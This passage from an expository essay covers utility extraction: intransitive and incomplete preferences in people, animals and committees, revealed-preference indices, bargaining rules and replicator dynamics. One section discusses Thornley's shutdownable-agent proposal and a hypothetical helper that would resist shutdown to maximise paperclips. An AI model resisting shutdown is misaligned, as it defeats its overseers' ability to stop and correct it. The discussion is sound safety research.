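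Rejection seems right in these cases, because the chooser would give up any option for some other one. But a circle may include only some of the options. Suppose the first chooser also meets a fourth option, D, and always turns it down. The utility function "anything but D" now has a $g$ of 3 bits and a MEG of 0.35 nats, half the maximum. A strict ranking with D far below the rest raises $g$ to 3.7 bits, but it takes 4.6 bits to specify one of the 24 rankings and only 2 to name the option to avoid. Kosoy's rule therefore picks "anything but D", and so does MEG, because adding a preference among A, B and C would make the predictions worse. This is a good answer, because a helper acting on it would avoid D without inventing a favourite among the other three.

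### Letting the utility depend on the menu

We can restore a perfect fit by letting the utility of an option depend on what else was available. For example, the function can give 1 for choosing A over B, B over C or C over A, and 0 otherwise. The circular chooser then has a $g$ of 3 bits and a MEG of 0.69 nats. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) describes a related device from economics. "Preference functions" can represent nontransitive preferences by comparing options two at a time instead of giving each option its own value.

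Kosoy's definition already allows this, because her utility functions can range over whole histories, and a history includes the menu. The only obstacle is description length. For eleven options, a ranking takes about 25 bits to specify, while a contrived utility function that lists an arbitrary winner for every pair takes 55. Either function gives its chooser a $g$ of 55 bits, so the chooser with a ranking has a surplus of about 30 bits and the one with an arbitrary list has none.

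The clockwise chooser is harder to exclude, because "take whichever comes sooner going clockwise" is a short rule. If a function that rewards following this rule takes 30 bits to write, the chooser has a surplus of 25 bits over a uniform baseline and counts as an agent that wants to go clockwise. A baseline weighted by simplicity removes the surplus, as it did for the thermostat, but it also removes most of the surplus of the chooser with a ranking.

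Such a function would be of little use to a helper. It gives the same top score to the right choice from any pair, so it provides no reason to bring about one pair rather than another. It also doesn't cover a choice among all eleven options, which is where a helper would need advice.

### Tversky's gambles

People often answer the same question differently on different days, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone really has circular preferences. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce circles reliably. He used five gambles, each printed on a card with a payoff and a disc whose black sector showed the chance of winning:

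| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The black sectors of neighbouring gambles look almost the same size, so Tversky expected some people to ignore the difference and choose the higher payoff. The difference in probability between a and e is obvious, so he expected the same people to choose e. Such a person prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

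Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and the eight whose answers showed signs of this pattern came back for five weekly sessions. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make it harder to remember earlier answers. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Six of the eight had circular majority choices, and Tversky found the departure from transitivity statistically significant for five of them.

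One student described the rule almost exactly as Tversky had predicted. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it. The pattern depended heavily on how far apart the gambles' probabilities were. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed it with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the gaps between the probabilities.

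This kind of rule greatly lowers a MEG score. Suppose someone chooses by payoff in nine of the ten pairs and reverses only a against e. The utility function that best predicts these choices ranks a and b equal at the top and d and e equal at the bottom, and it scores 0.18 nats out of a possible 0.69. That is about as low as the score of the mouse that missed the cheese one time in five, although this person follows a rule without error. The epsilon-greedy model, which treats one choice in ten as a mistake, beats chance by 0.37 nats.

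### Circular preferences or changing ones?

Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that this confuses changing preferences with circular ones. Their example is a dissertation adviser who teaches in a different building on each of three days and, when offered two places to meet a student, always picks the nearer one. Her ranking of the places is transitive on any given day. Over the three days, though, she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time, so Tversky's rule would count her preferences as circular.

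The same thing happens when three voters with different rankings decide by majority, and Regenwetter and colleagues propose a test that this kind of averaging can't fool. If someone has a transitive ranking on every occasion, then whenever she prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$ she also prefers $x$ to $z$. The proportions of her choices must therefore satisfy

$$P_{xy}+P_{yz}-P_{xz}\le 1.$$

The adviser passes, since $\tfrac23+\tfrac23-\tfrac13=1$. Another adviser, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%, fails, because the last figure would have to be at least 80%. His majority choices follow the order A, B, C, but no mixture of rankings could produce these percentages.

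When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, six of the eight students broke at least one of the inequalities, but only one did so by more than chance would explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, updating the payoffs and adding two new sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, two showed significant violations, both from the same student. They also reanalysed 107 data sets from earlier studies, pooled across participants, and found four significant violations, about as many as chance alone would produce.

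These results undermine the claim that circular preferences are common, but they don't show that Tversky's students had none. Tversky screened his students to find out whether circles could be produced at all, and an unscreened sample isn't a test of that. Someone with a fixed circular preference who chose against it by mistake a third of the time would also pass the test, because her choices would match the adviser's proportions exactly. Regenwetter and colleagues reasonably find theories with very high error rates unsatisfying, but the adviser's story also depends on a hidden cause that changes from day to day. They estimate that their test would detect about 77% of alternatives, but they drew those alternatives at random from all possible patterns of choice, and a slightly noisy follower of Tversky's rule may be harder to detect.

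*Testing Transitivity* describes a continuing debate over how to separate random error, changing preferences and true intransitivity. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) examines whether a transitive model could account for random choices that come from nontransitive preferences. In its model, a person chooses how likely she is to pick each option, weighing the value of the options against a penalty that depends on how she spreads her choices. Under suitable assumptions, the transitive and nontransitive accounts predict the same behaviour, so the data may not settle which is right.

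The adviser's MEG depends on the target variables. If the target is where the meeting takes place, her score is zero, as it is for the perfectly regular circle. If the analyst records which building she is in and makes the target the distance she walks, she gets the maximum score, because every choice is the best one. MacDermott and colleagues similarly point out that MEG captures the full goal-directedness of an agent that takes instructions only when the instruction is among the targets.

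### Jays, bees and worms

Some of the strongest evidence of intransitive choice comes from birds. The biologist Tom Waite let 12 gray jays in Canada choose between pairs of wire-mesh tubes. The options were one raisin 28 cm inside a tube (a), two raisins at 42 cm (b) and three at 56 cm (c). Walking farther into a tube presumably feels more dangerous to a jay. Each bird chose 50 times from each pair. All 12 chose a over b more often than not, and all 12 chose b over c, in some cases almost every time. Between a and c, the birds chose a between 32% and 60% of the time, and none clearly preferred a.

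Most of the jays were therefore closer to being undecided between a and c than to having fully circular preferences. The inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues use sets a minimum on how often a bird should choose a over c, even if its ranking changes from visit to visit. Eight of the 12 birds fell short of that minimum, some only narrowly. The bird furthest below it chose a over c 48% of the time, against a minimum of 78%. Regenwetter and colleagues found significant violations in four of the birds, a higher rate than in either of the student experiments.

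A jay might follow something like Tversky's rule, staying near the entrance unless the extra food is substantial. Waite also considered that the jays might be maximising their rate of food intake. They were storing food for the winter, so the value of a raisin depended partly on how soon the bird could come back and what it would find then. A bird that keeps meeting tubes with one and three raisins has more to come back for than one that keeps meeting tubes with one and two. Waite showed with a simple model that a bird maximising its intake rate, with some error, could choose intransitively for this reason, though he did not claim that his jays were doing so. If they were, it would be a mistake to treat "one raisin at 28 cm" as an outcome, because what mattered to the bird was the whole day's store.

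The evidence from insects is weaker. In *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994), Sharoni Shafir gave 15 bees choices between artificial flowers that varied in depth and in how much sugar water they held. Three of them preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A. Regenwetter and colleagues criticise this study, and Waite's original analysis, for looking at only one possible circle and testing each pair separately, which makes false positives more likely.

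*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces the roundworm's intransitive choices to single sensory neurons, in which one option changes the response to a second option more than the second changes the response to the first. A description of that neuron predicts these choices better than any ranking could, so it would be reasonable to call the worm a "device" when it makes them. The worm might still have goals in other settings.

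### When a third option changes the choice

Biologists often report a separate failure, menu sensitivity, alongside circularity. A chooser is menu-sensitive if adding a third option changes its preference between the first two. Marketers call one form of this the decoy effect, in which adding an option clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, makes people more likely to choose A.

A circular chooser must also be inconsistent across menus. If it takes A from a menu of all three options, it still takes C when only A and C are on offer. But a chooser can be inconsistent across menus without being circular. Someone can rank the options consistently in pairs and still switch from A to B when C is added. A measure based only on this person's choices from pairs would give a perfect score and produce a ranking that wrongly predicts the choice from all three.

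Slime moulds seem to have preferences that don't run in a circle but do depend on which options are available. *Physarum polycephalum* is a single-celled organism without a brain that creeps towards food and avoids light. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered it foods that differed in quality and in how brightly they were lit. Its choices between pairs formed a consistent ranking, but adding a poor third option made one of the original two more attractive. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* contrasts this result with house-hunting ants of the genus *Temnothorax*, whose colonies don't show the effect in some situations. Shafir, Waite and Smith, in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* (2002), found that both species' choices depended on the available options. Both had also shown intransitive choices. An unattractive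 third option increased the appeal of the original option it more closely resembled.

Menu sensitivity matters for extraction because a helper will often have more options than the person it's helping ever had. If a preference changes when a third option is added, it is hard to know which preference to extend to a menu of thousands of options.

### Grading inconsistency in money

Economists usually judge how far a chooser falls short of having a utility function by looking at purchases, so they can measure a bad choice in money. Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2 in the first week, and a shopper buys two apples and four loaves for $10. In the second week the prices are reversed, and she buys four apples and two loaves, also for $10. In each week she could have bought the other week's basket for $8. In the first week she reveals that she prefers the first basket to the second, and in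 the second week she reveals the opposite.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out preferences that run in a circle. In week $t$, a shopper faces prices $p_t$ and buys basket $x_t$. Basket $x_t$ is revealed preferred to $x_s$ if she could have afforded $x_s$ when she bought $x_t$, or if a chain of such comparisons leads from $x_t$ to $x_s$. The axiom then requires that $x_t$ cost at least as much as $x_s$ at prices $p_s$.

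Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if some utility function that always values more of a good explains all of them. The proof also provides the function. When the axiom holds, there are numbers $U_t$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t$, one pair for each purchase, such that the shopper maximises

$$u(x)=\min_t\big\{U_t+\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x-x_t)\big\}.$$

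This is a form of utility extraction, half a century older than the "Utiliscope". It has no penalty for complexity, and the function can have as many pieces as there are purchases. Afriat's theorem still excludes some behaviour because the utility depends only on what the shopper buys, not on the prices she faces. If it could also depend on prices, every list of purchases would fit some utility function, just as every circular chooser has a utility function that depends on the menu.

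Few people satisfy the axiom perfectly over many decisions, so economists measure how far they fall short with the critical cost efficiency index. They multiply every budget by the same factor, at most 1, when working out what the shopper could have afforded. The index is the largest factor at which the contradictions disappear, so a perfectly consistent shopper has an index of 1. Our shopper's index is 0.8, because at 80% of her budget she could only just have afforded the other basket, which removes the contradiction.

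Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum turned the money pump into a measure in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011). If the two sets of prices keep alternating, a trader can buy each basket in the week when it costs $8 and sell it to the shopper in the week when she pays $10. The trader makes $4 on every $20 of sales, so the shopper's money pump index is 20%. Echenique, Lee and Shum found many violations in records of households' food purchases, but most were not severe.

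In large experiments, too, people choose fairly consistently. For *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman had 1,182 Dutch adults divide a budget between two accounts 25 times. The exchange rate between the accounts varied, and participants knew that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The participants' average efficiency index was 0.88, so removing the contradictions in their choices meant shrinking their budgets by about 12% on average. People whose index was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth. Researchers have since applied the same index to language models.

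When choices don't involve prices, there is no easy way to allow for small mistakes, and people look less consistent. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), participants made 75 choices among seven lotteries, from 15 different menus over five rounds. About 26% always chose as though they had one stable ranking, with ties allowed. Transitivity held for 49%, but only 28.5% satisfied the weak axiom of revealed preference, which also requires consistency across menus. Another 7% repeatedly avoided or put off choosing from at least one menu, which looks like a failure of completeness rather than of transitivity.

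The index compares a shopper with the nearest consistent chooser, while MEG and Kosoy's $g$ compare a system with chance or with other policies. So an index of 0.88 doesn't mean that she is 88% of an agent. Even a one-line script that spends half of any budget on each of two goods gets a perfect index of 1, because it buys exactly what someone maximising the product of the two quantities would buy.

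## Committees whose members can block one another

A group whose members can veto changes may have no preference at all between two options, which violates the completeness axiom. Someone with circular preferences, by contrast, still prefers one of any two options to the other. For example, suppose two people share a plain cheese pizza and will swap it for another only if both would gain. Both prefer any topping to plain cheese, but one prefers pepperoni to mushroom and the other prefers the reverse. They will accept whichever of these two toppings they are offered first, and then refuse to swap it for the other.

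This example is slightly adapted from John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019). The pair's final pizza depends on which one they started with and the order of the offers. But every swap makes both of them better off, so no series of swaps can leave them with a pizza they rank below one they had earlier, and nobody can extract money from them through a cycle of trades.

Giving pepperoni and mushroom the same number would not capture this. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), distinguishes indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars each will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with an extra dollar. This test for a gap isn't conclusive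 by itself, since a person might ignore a dollar when so much else is at stake. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly which rationality conditions must hold for such a test to reveal incomplete preferences.

Gaps like these are not necessarily a defect. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory and found it hard to accept even as an ideal.

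Wentworth argues that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite list of options, though some preferences require more than two members. He also applies the idea to systems whose preferences depend on their past, such as financial markets. After a boom and a crash that leave prices where they began, wealth is distributed differently among the traders, so the market as a whole holds a different portfolio. The traders would never agree to restore the old distribution, because some would lose wealth. The market therefore has no preference between the two distributions, just as the pair has none between pepperoni and mushroom.

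### Telling a committee from a reluctant individual

From the outside, a committee that keeps refusing offers looks much like one person who dislikes change. Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing between a flat by the park (A), which Ann prefers, and a flat by the station (B), which Ben prefers. A third option, A−, is the park flat at a slightly higher rent. It is worse than A for both of them, but each cares more about the location than about the difference in rent. They switch only if both gain. The three options give six possible situations of the form "holding X, offered Y", and we can try to explain what they do with a single utility function.

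| Situation | Ann and Ben | Ranking A, B, A− | A and B tied, A− below | A = 10, B = 5, A− = 0, switching costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold A, offered A− | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Hold A−, offered A | Switch | Switch | Switch | Switch |
| Hold A, offered B | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Hold B, offered A | Stay | Switch | Stay | Stay |
| Hold A−, offered B | Stay | Switch | Switch | Stay |
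| Hold B, offered A− | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Correct | | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

No strict ranking can predict more than four of the six choices correctly, because it always predicts one switch between A and B and one between A− and B, and neither happens. Ties help only if a person who is indifferent stays put, and even then they can't explain all six choices, because B would have to be tied with both A and A−, although A is better than A−. On this evidence, Ann and Ben could still be one person who doesn't bother to switch unless she gains more than 6.

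Now add B−, the station flat at a higher rent. It is worse than B for both of them, but Ben still prefers it to either version of the park flat and Ann still doesn't. If a single person with utility function $u$ and switching cost $c$ made the couple's choices, she would switch from A− to A and from B− to B, so

$$[u(A)-u(A^-)]+[u(B)-u(B^-)]>2c.$$

She would also refuse to switch from A− to B or from B− to A, so

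$$[u(B)-u(A^-)]+[u(A)-u(B^-)]\le 2c.$$

The left-hand sides contain the same four terms, so the two statements can't both be true. This means no utility function with a fixed switching cost fits, which we couldn't have shown with only the first three options.

Another common model of indecision also fails on these four options. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each option an upper and a lower utility, so two options may not be comparable. They show how choice data can reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete, and apply their methods to Ohio's 2018 midterm elections. Suppose that one option beats another exactly when its lower utility exceeds the other's upper utility. For Ann and Ben, A beats A− but B doesn't beat A−, so A's lower utility must be higher than B's. But B beats B− and A doesn't beat B−, so B's lower utility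 must also be higher than A's, which is a contradiction.

A switching cost that varies from one switch to another can still imitate the couple, however. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the amounts that Ann and Ben would gain from a switch. Both gain exactly when the smaller amount is positive, and

$$\min(\Delta_1,\Delta_2)=\frac{\Delta_1+\Delta_2}{2}-\frac{|\Delta_1-\Delta_2|}{2}.$$

The couple therefore behaves exactly like one person who values each flat at the average of Ann's and Ben's values but dislikes moving, so that she switches only when her gain exceeds half the difference between their gains. Observing more of the couple's choices could not rule this person out. But specifying how much she dislikes each move requires specifying how Ann's and Ben's values differ, so a description of her is no shorter than a description of the two of them.

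### The committee's scores

Existing measures give Ann and Ben low scores. Suppose each of the six situations is equally likely and utility depends only on which flat they end up with. There are 64 deterministic policies, and for any utility function at least 12 of them do as well as the couple, so $g$ is at most 2.4 bits. A chooser that followed a strict ranking would have a $g$ of 6 bits. Every utility function that reaches 2.4 bits ranks B between A and A−. A helper acting on one of them would move the couple from the station to the park, against Ben's wishes.

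MEG is 0.12 nats out of a possible 0.69 for the six situations, and 0.09 nats for the twelve that arise once we add B−. The utility function that best predicts the twelve choices gives A and B the same utility, and A− and B− the same lower utility. It predicts that the couple will switch from A− to B three times out of four, but they never do.

Goals are still useful for describing the couple, despite the low scores. With ten options there are 90 situations, so a table of what the couple does in each takes 90 bits. Two rankings of the ten options take only 44 bits to specify, and they predict all 90 choices. The agent/device test would eventually classify the couple as a device only because Orseau and colleagues put no committees on their list of possible agents.

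A measure of agency that included committees would also need to penalize size, because a committee with enough members is no better than a contrived utility function. Some patterns of preference among ten options need a committee of five, and describing five rankings takes 109 bits, more than a table of the preferences themselves.

### Would the members make a deal?

If committees whose members can block one another always turned into maximisers, an observer could wait for a utility function to appear. Many people in AI alignment expected advanced AI to develop a utility function, because they believed "coherence theorems" proved that any agent without one would throw away things it valued.

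Thornley checked the theorems cited for the claim that agents without a coherent utility function are liable to choose strategies worse than some available alternative, and found that none of them proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about such strategies, and the Complete Class Theorem, which is, assumes that the agent's preferences are complete.

Money pumps rest on assumptions about how agents choose. In the standard money pump against incomplete preferences, an agent swaps A for B and then B for A−, which is worse than A. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but the agent doesn't have to make both. Thornley suggests that it should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. He argues that this policy protects it from every such pump without making it act against a preference. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to let past options affect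 present choices. Thornley replies in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) that someone who wants to build an agent with incomplete preferences only needs such a policy to be possible.

The veto committee doesn't need this policy, because it never swaps A for B to begin with. Its weakness is that it misses gains. Wentworth came to accept this after a colleague persuaded him that his earlier essay was wrong, and he set out the argument with David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). John and David are sharing a pizza, and they value the toppings as follows:

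| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni. They could do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

Suppose that over many evenings John and David are offered anchovy 20 times when they have mushroom, and pepperoni 40 times when they have anchovy. John agrees never to use his veto, and David agrees to toss a coin each time to decide whether to use his. On average, they eat mushroom 20 fewer times than they would without the agreement, pepperoni 20 more times, and anchovy just as often, and each gains 20 points. The coin matters because if David never used his veto, he would gain nothing and John would gain 60.

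Wentworth and Lorell argue that a deal of this kind is available whenever a system prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either. Once the members have made every such deal, the remaining preferences fit a utility function. They also challenge economists who say that markets have no single utility function, arguing that someone could then earn a fee by arranging the missing deals.

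The argument depends on John and David being short-sighted when they trade and far-sighted when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this, and reply that the combination makes sense when a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences of a short-sighted system in advance. They also concede that members who expect different offers may not find odds that suit both. The contract also needs both kinds of offer to occur, because if nobody ever offers pepperoni for anchovy, David has nothing to give John in return.

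A committee that plans ahead can get the gain without a contract. If John and David know that anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni, they can accept both swaps as a single plan, because both prefer pepperoni to the topping they started with. Sami Petersen turns this into a general rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). At each point, the agent considers the plans that its preferences permit and picks one that no other such plan beat at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty and without completing its preferences.

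One worry about Petersen's rule is that, as the agent turns down more and more options, it might come to act as though its preferences were complete. Petersen shows that when an agent can't foresee its later choices, this doesn't happen unless new options appear, and even then the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the process can go. For agents that can see ahead, his example is a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the agent then does all the completing of its preferences at the first step.

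The contract argument shows that a far-sighted designer might have reason to complete a short-sighted system's preferences, but not that a system able to plan must complete its own. So a committee won't necessarily turn into a maximiser if we wait. The timing of observation also matters, because someone who saw the mule only after it had set off would conclude that it preferred hay.

### What extraction should return

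A natural answer is to return several utility functions instead of one. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that this is possible for lotteries. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, states the result: under suitable conditions, there is a set $\mathcal U$ of utility functions such that

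$$p\succsim q\iff E_p[u]\ge E_q[u]\ \text{ for every }u\in\mathcal U,$$

where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". One lottery is at least as good as another only if every function in the set agrees. Apart from completeness, the conditions are essentially the ones von Neumann and Morgenstern used, with a slightly stronger version of continuity. Evren compares an agent of this kind to a coalition whose members approve a change only when nobody loses by it.

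The set is unique in a sense that Dubra and colleagues make precise, but this uniqueness doesn't identify the members. If Ann and Ben took in a lodger whose utility for each flat was the average of theirs, he would never veto a switch they both wanted, so their choices would stay the same. The set also doesn't specify what happens when the functions rank two options differently. Ann and Ben stay where they are, and *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a model by Masatlioglu and Ok that works the same way. Another agent might toss a coin, so a procedure should return the rule for such cases along with the set.

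With both, a helper could safely find Ann and Ben a lower rent on their current flat. But if they had no flat and asked the helper to choose one, the set would rule out only A− and B−. Evren notes that Aumann's older approach, which fits one utility function that respects every preference the agent does have, leads to an option that no other beats. One such function ties A with B and ranks A− and B− below them. It would be an acceptable guide for finding the couple their first flat, but a bad one once they live in A−, because it recommends B as highly as A, and Ann objects to B.

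To choose between A and B, the helper needs a bargaining rule. The mathematician John Nash proposed maximising the product of the members' gains over what they would have without a deal. If John and David have plain cheese and can't get sausage, the products are 2 for mushroom, 6 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy, so they should have pepperoni. Adding their utilities also selects pepperoni, by 5 to 4 over anchovy. But multiplying all of David's numbers by ten, which doesn't change his preferences, makes anchovy win by 31 to 23. Nash's rule avoids this problem because multiplying one person's numbers by ten multiplies every product by ten.

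However, Nash's rule depends on how many members there are, and their choices may not reveal this. A committee of three people with David's tastes and one with John's would accept and refuse the same swaps as John and David. The product for pepperoni would then be $2^3\times3=24$ and the product for anchovy $3^3\times1=27$, so of the three pizzas Nash's rule would select anchovy. A procedure given only swaps therefore needs a bargaining rule from another source. The best it can do is return the set and leave A and B unranked. Rejecting the committee as a non-agent would be too cautious, because it would discard the clear preference for A over A−.

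The way people collect data can hide incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the standard method of gathering human preferences to train AI systems because it makes people choose between two answers, even when they can't compare them. The paper argues that this can make a fully rational person look irrational. If Ann and Ben had to choose between A and B and tossed a coin each time, an analyst would interpret their choices as either indifference or noise.

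Fitting one utility function would be particularly dangerous where a designer has created the gaps on purpose. Thornley proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time before someone shuts them down. Suppose such an agent wants paperclips and can either allow or resist shutdown:

| | Stops early | Stops late | Average number of paperclips |
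|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

Resisting shutdown leaves the agent with one fewer paperclip whether it stops early or late, and the agent doesn't care when it stops, so it allows shutdown. Thornley and his co-authors have trained simple agents in this way with good results. But a helper that extracted the goal "as many paperclips as possible" from the agent's other choices and maximised the average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. The extracted function leaves out what made the original system safe, as it did with the quantilizer.

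A set of utility functions that must all agree also misdescribes a group that votes by majority. If the number of voters is odd and each has a strict ranking, the majority's preferences are complete, but they can form a cycle. The group can even move to an option that everyone likes less than the one it started with. Suppose three voters rank four options as A, A−, B, C; as B, C, A, A−; and as C, A, A−, B. Majorities will replace A with C, then C with B, then B with A−, although all three voters prefer A to A−. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) uses coalitions to represent preferences that may be neither complete nor transitive. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds incompleteness and intransitivity together in its data and notes that nobody has yet tested a model of this kind that also keeps the usual treatment of risk.

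In 2025 Richard Ngo went further and proposed treating agents in general as coalitions of smaller agents, an idea he called coalitional agency. On this view the decision procedure is part of the agent, because it has to give the members reason to cooperate and to be honest about what they want. In a later essay on goal-models, Ngo similarly writes that the interesting part of a parliament is how its members disagree, bargain and compromise, even though one could describe it as producing laws at random with certain probabilities. He suspects that a model of the world may also consist of many partial models that must agree enough to make a prediction, and he thinks of goals in the same way.

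Ngo also doubts that goals assign a value to every possible outcome. An architect may know how the parts of an ideal cathedral should fit together without being able to say how much worse each flawed cathedral would be, or which gamble between two of them to accept. Unlike a utility function, a goal-model could leave these questions open. For a committee like John and David, the goal-model would have to include how they settle disagreements, which their record of accepted and refused pizzas doesn't show.

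## Natural selection

In natural selection, inherited traits that help organisms to reproduce become more common without anyone choosing them. Unlike a committee, it has no members who each want something, even if the whole doesn't. But its results look like the work of an agent, because it produces designs that a random search would almost never find.

Suppose a gene has 100 positions with four possible letters at each, and one sequence works best. Finding it by drawing whole sequences at random would take about $4^{100}$, or $1.6\times10^{60}$, attempts. Suppose also that every correct letter helps a little on its own, and that mutations spread if they add a correct letter and die out otherwise. A random sequence has about 75 wrong letters. When $k$ letters are wrong, a random mutation corrects one of them with probability $k/300$, so the next improvement takes $300/k$ mutations on average,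 and the whole search takes only about 1,500. In real genes, the effect of one letter often depends on others, which makes the search harder, but selection still has an enormous advantage over random search.

With a uniform baseline, finding the best of $4^{100}$ sequences gives a $g$ of 200 bits. A utility function that specifies the sequence also takes about 200 bits, which leaves no surplus. "Maximise fitness" is much shorter, and would leave a large surplus if it were the right description. This helps explain the worry in *Finding Goals in the World Model* that an agency detector might rate evolution above a human. The MATS group planned to have a classifier pick out the human operator, and noted that PreDCA also narrows the search to agents causally responsible for the AI's existence. That restriction would remove most chess bots but might not remove evolution, since evolution produced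 the people who built the AI.

### When mean fitness rises

We can test "maximise fitness" with the replicator equation, the standard model of selection among types that breed true. If type $i$ makes up a fraction $x_i$ of the population and reproduces at rate $f_i$ (its fitness), then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\,(f_i-\bar f),\qquad \bar f=\sum_i x_i f_i.$$

Types with above-average fitness become more common. The mean fitness $\bar f$ then changes at the rate

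$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt}=\sum_i x_i(f_i-\bar f)^2+\sum_i x_i\frac{df_i}{dt}.$$

The first term is the variance in fitness. It gives the effect of changing frequencies with each type's fitness held fixed, and it is never negative. The second term gives the effect of changes in the types' fitnesses, and it can be positive or negative.

In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher published his "fundamental theorem" of natural selection, which covers only the part of the change in mean fitness due directly to selection. That part equals the genetic variance in fitness or, in sexual species, the portion of it that comes from adding up the effects of individual genes. Fisher attributed the rest of the change to the environment, even when all that has changed is which neighbours an organism has. The theorem therefore does not imply that mean fitness always rises, although people often read it that way.

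Mean fitness rises if each type's fitness is constant, because the second term is then zero. It also rises if fitness depends on encounters and both parties to an encounter always get the same payoff. In that case the second term equals the first, so mean fitness rises at a rate of twice the variance. Two copies of a gene in the same body get the same payoff because they survive or die together.

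### A population that goes round in a circle

Mean fitness need not rise when one type's gain is another's loss. Let $r$, $p$ and $s$ be the fractions of a population that play rock, paper and scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The replicator equation becomes

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=r(s-p),\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=p(r-s),\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}=s(p-r).$$

Mean fitness is always zero, because wins and losses cancel. The product of the three fractions doesn't change either:

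$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(rps)=(s-p)+(r-s)+(p-r)=0.$$

If a population starts with 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors, the product of the three shares stays at 0.024. Each type in turn rises to 60% and falls to about 13%, and then the population returns to its starting proportions.

Fisher's theorem still holds. At the start, the variance in fitness is 0.064, so the first term is +0.064. The second term is −0.064 because paper is spreading and scissors are declining, which lowers the fitness of the rock players who make up most of the population.

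No function of the population's state can keep rising here, because each cycle returns the population to its starting state and the function to its starting value. This is also why no utility function fits a chooser with circular preferences. The product $rps$ stays constant throughout the cycle, so it can't be used to predict which way the population will move.

The product of the three types' frequencies stays constant only if winners gain exactly as much as losers lose. If winners gain more, the product rises until the three types are equally common. If they gain less, the product falls, and the swings grow until a finite population loses one of its types.

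### Lizards and bacteria

Male side-blotched lizards in California play a version of this game. Orange-throated males take large territories from their rivals and guard as many as six females, according to The New York Times (2026). Blue-throated males guard one or two. Yellow-throated males hold no territory and mate in secret with females on other males' land. This works well against orange males, who have too much ground to watch, but badly against blue males. Sinervo and Lively (1996) reported in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* that the frequencies of the three colours oscillated over six years in the field. Each colour could invade a population of one other colour when rare, but could be invaded by the third when common.

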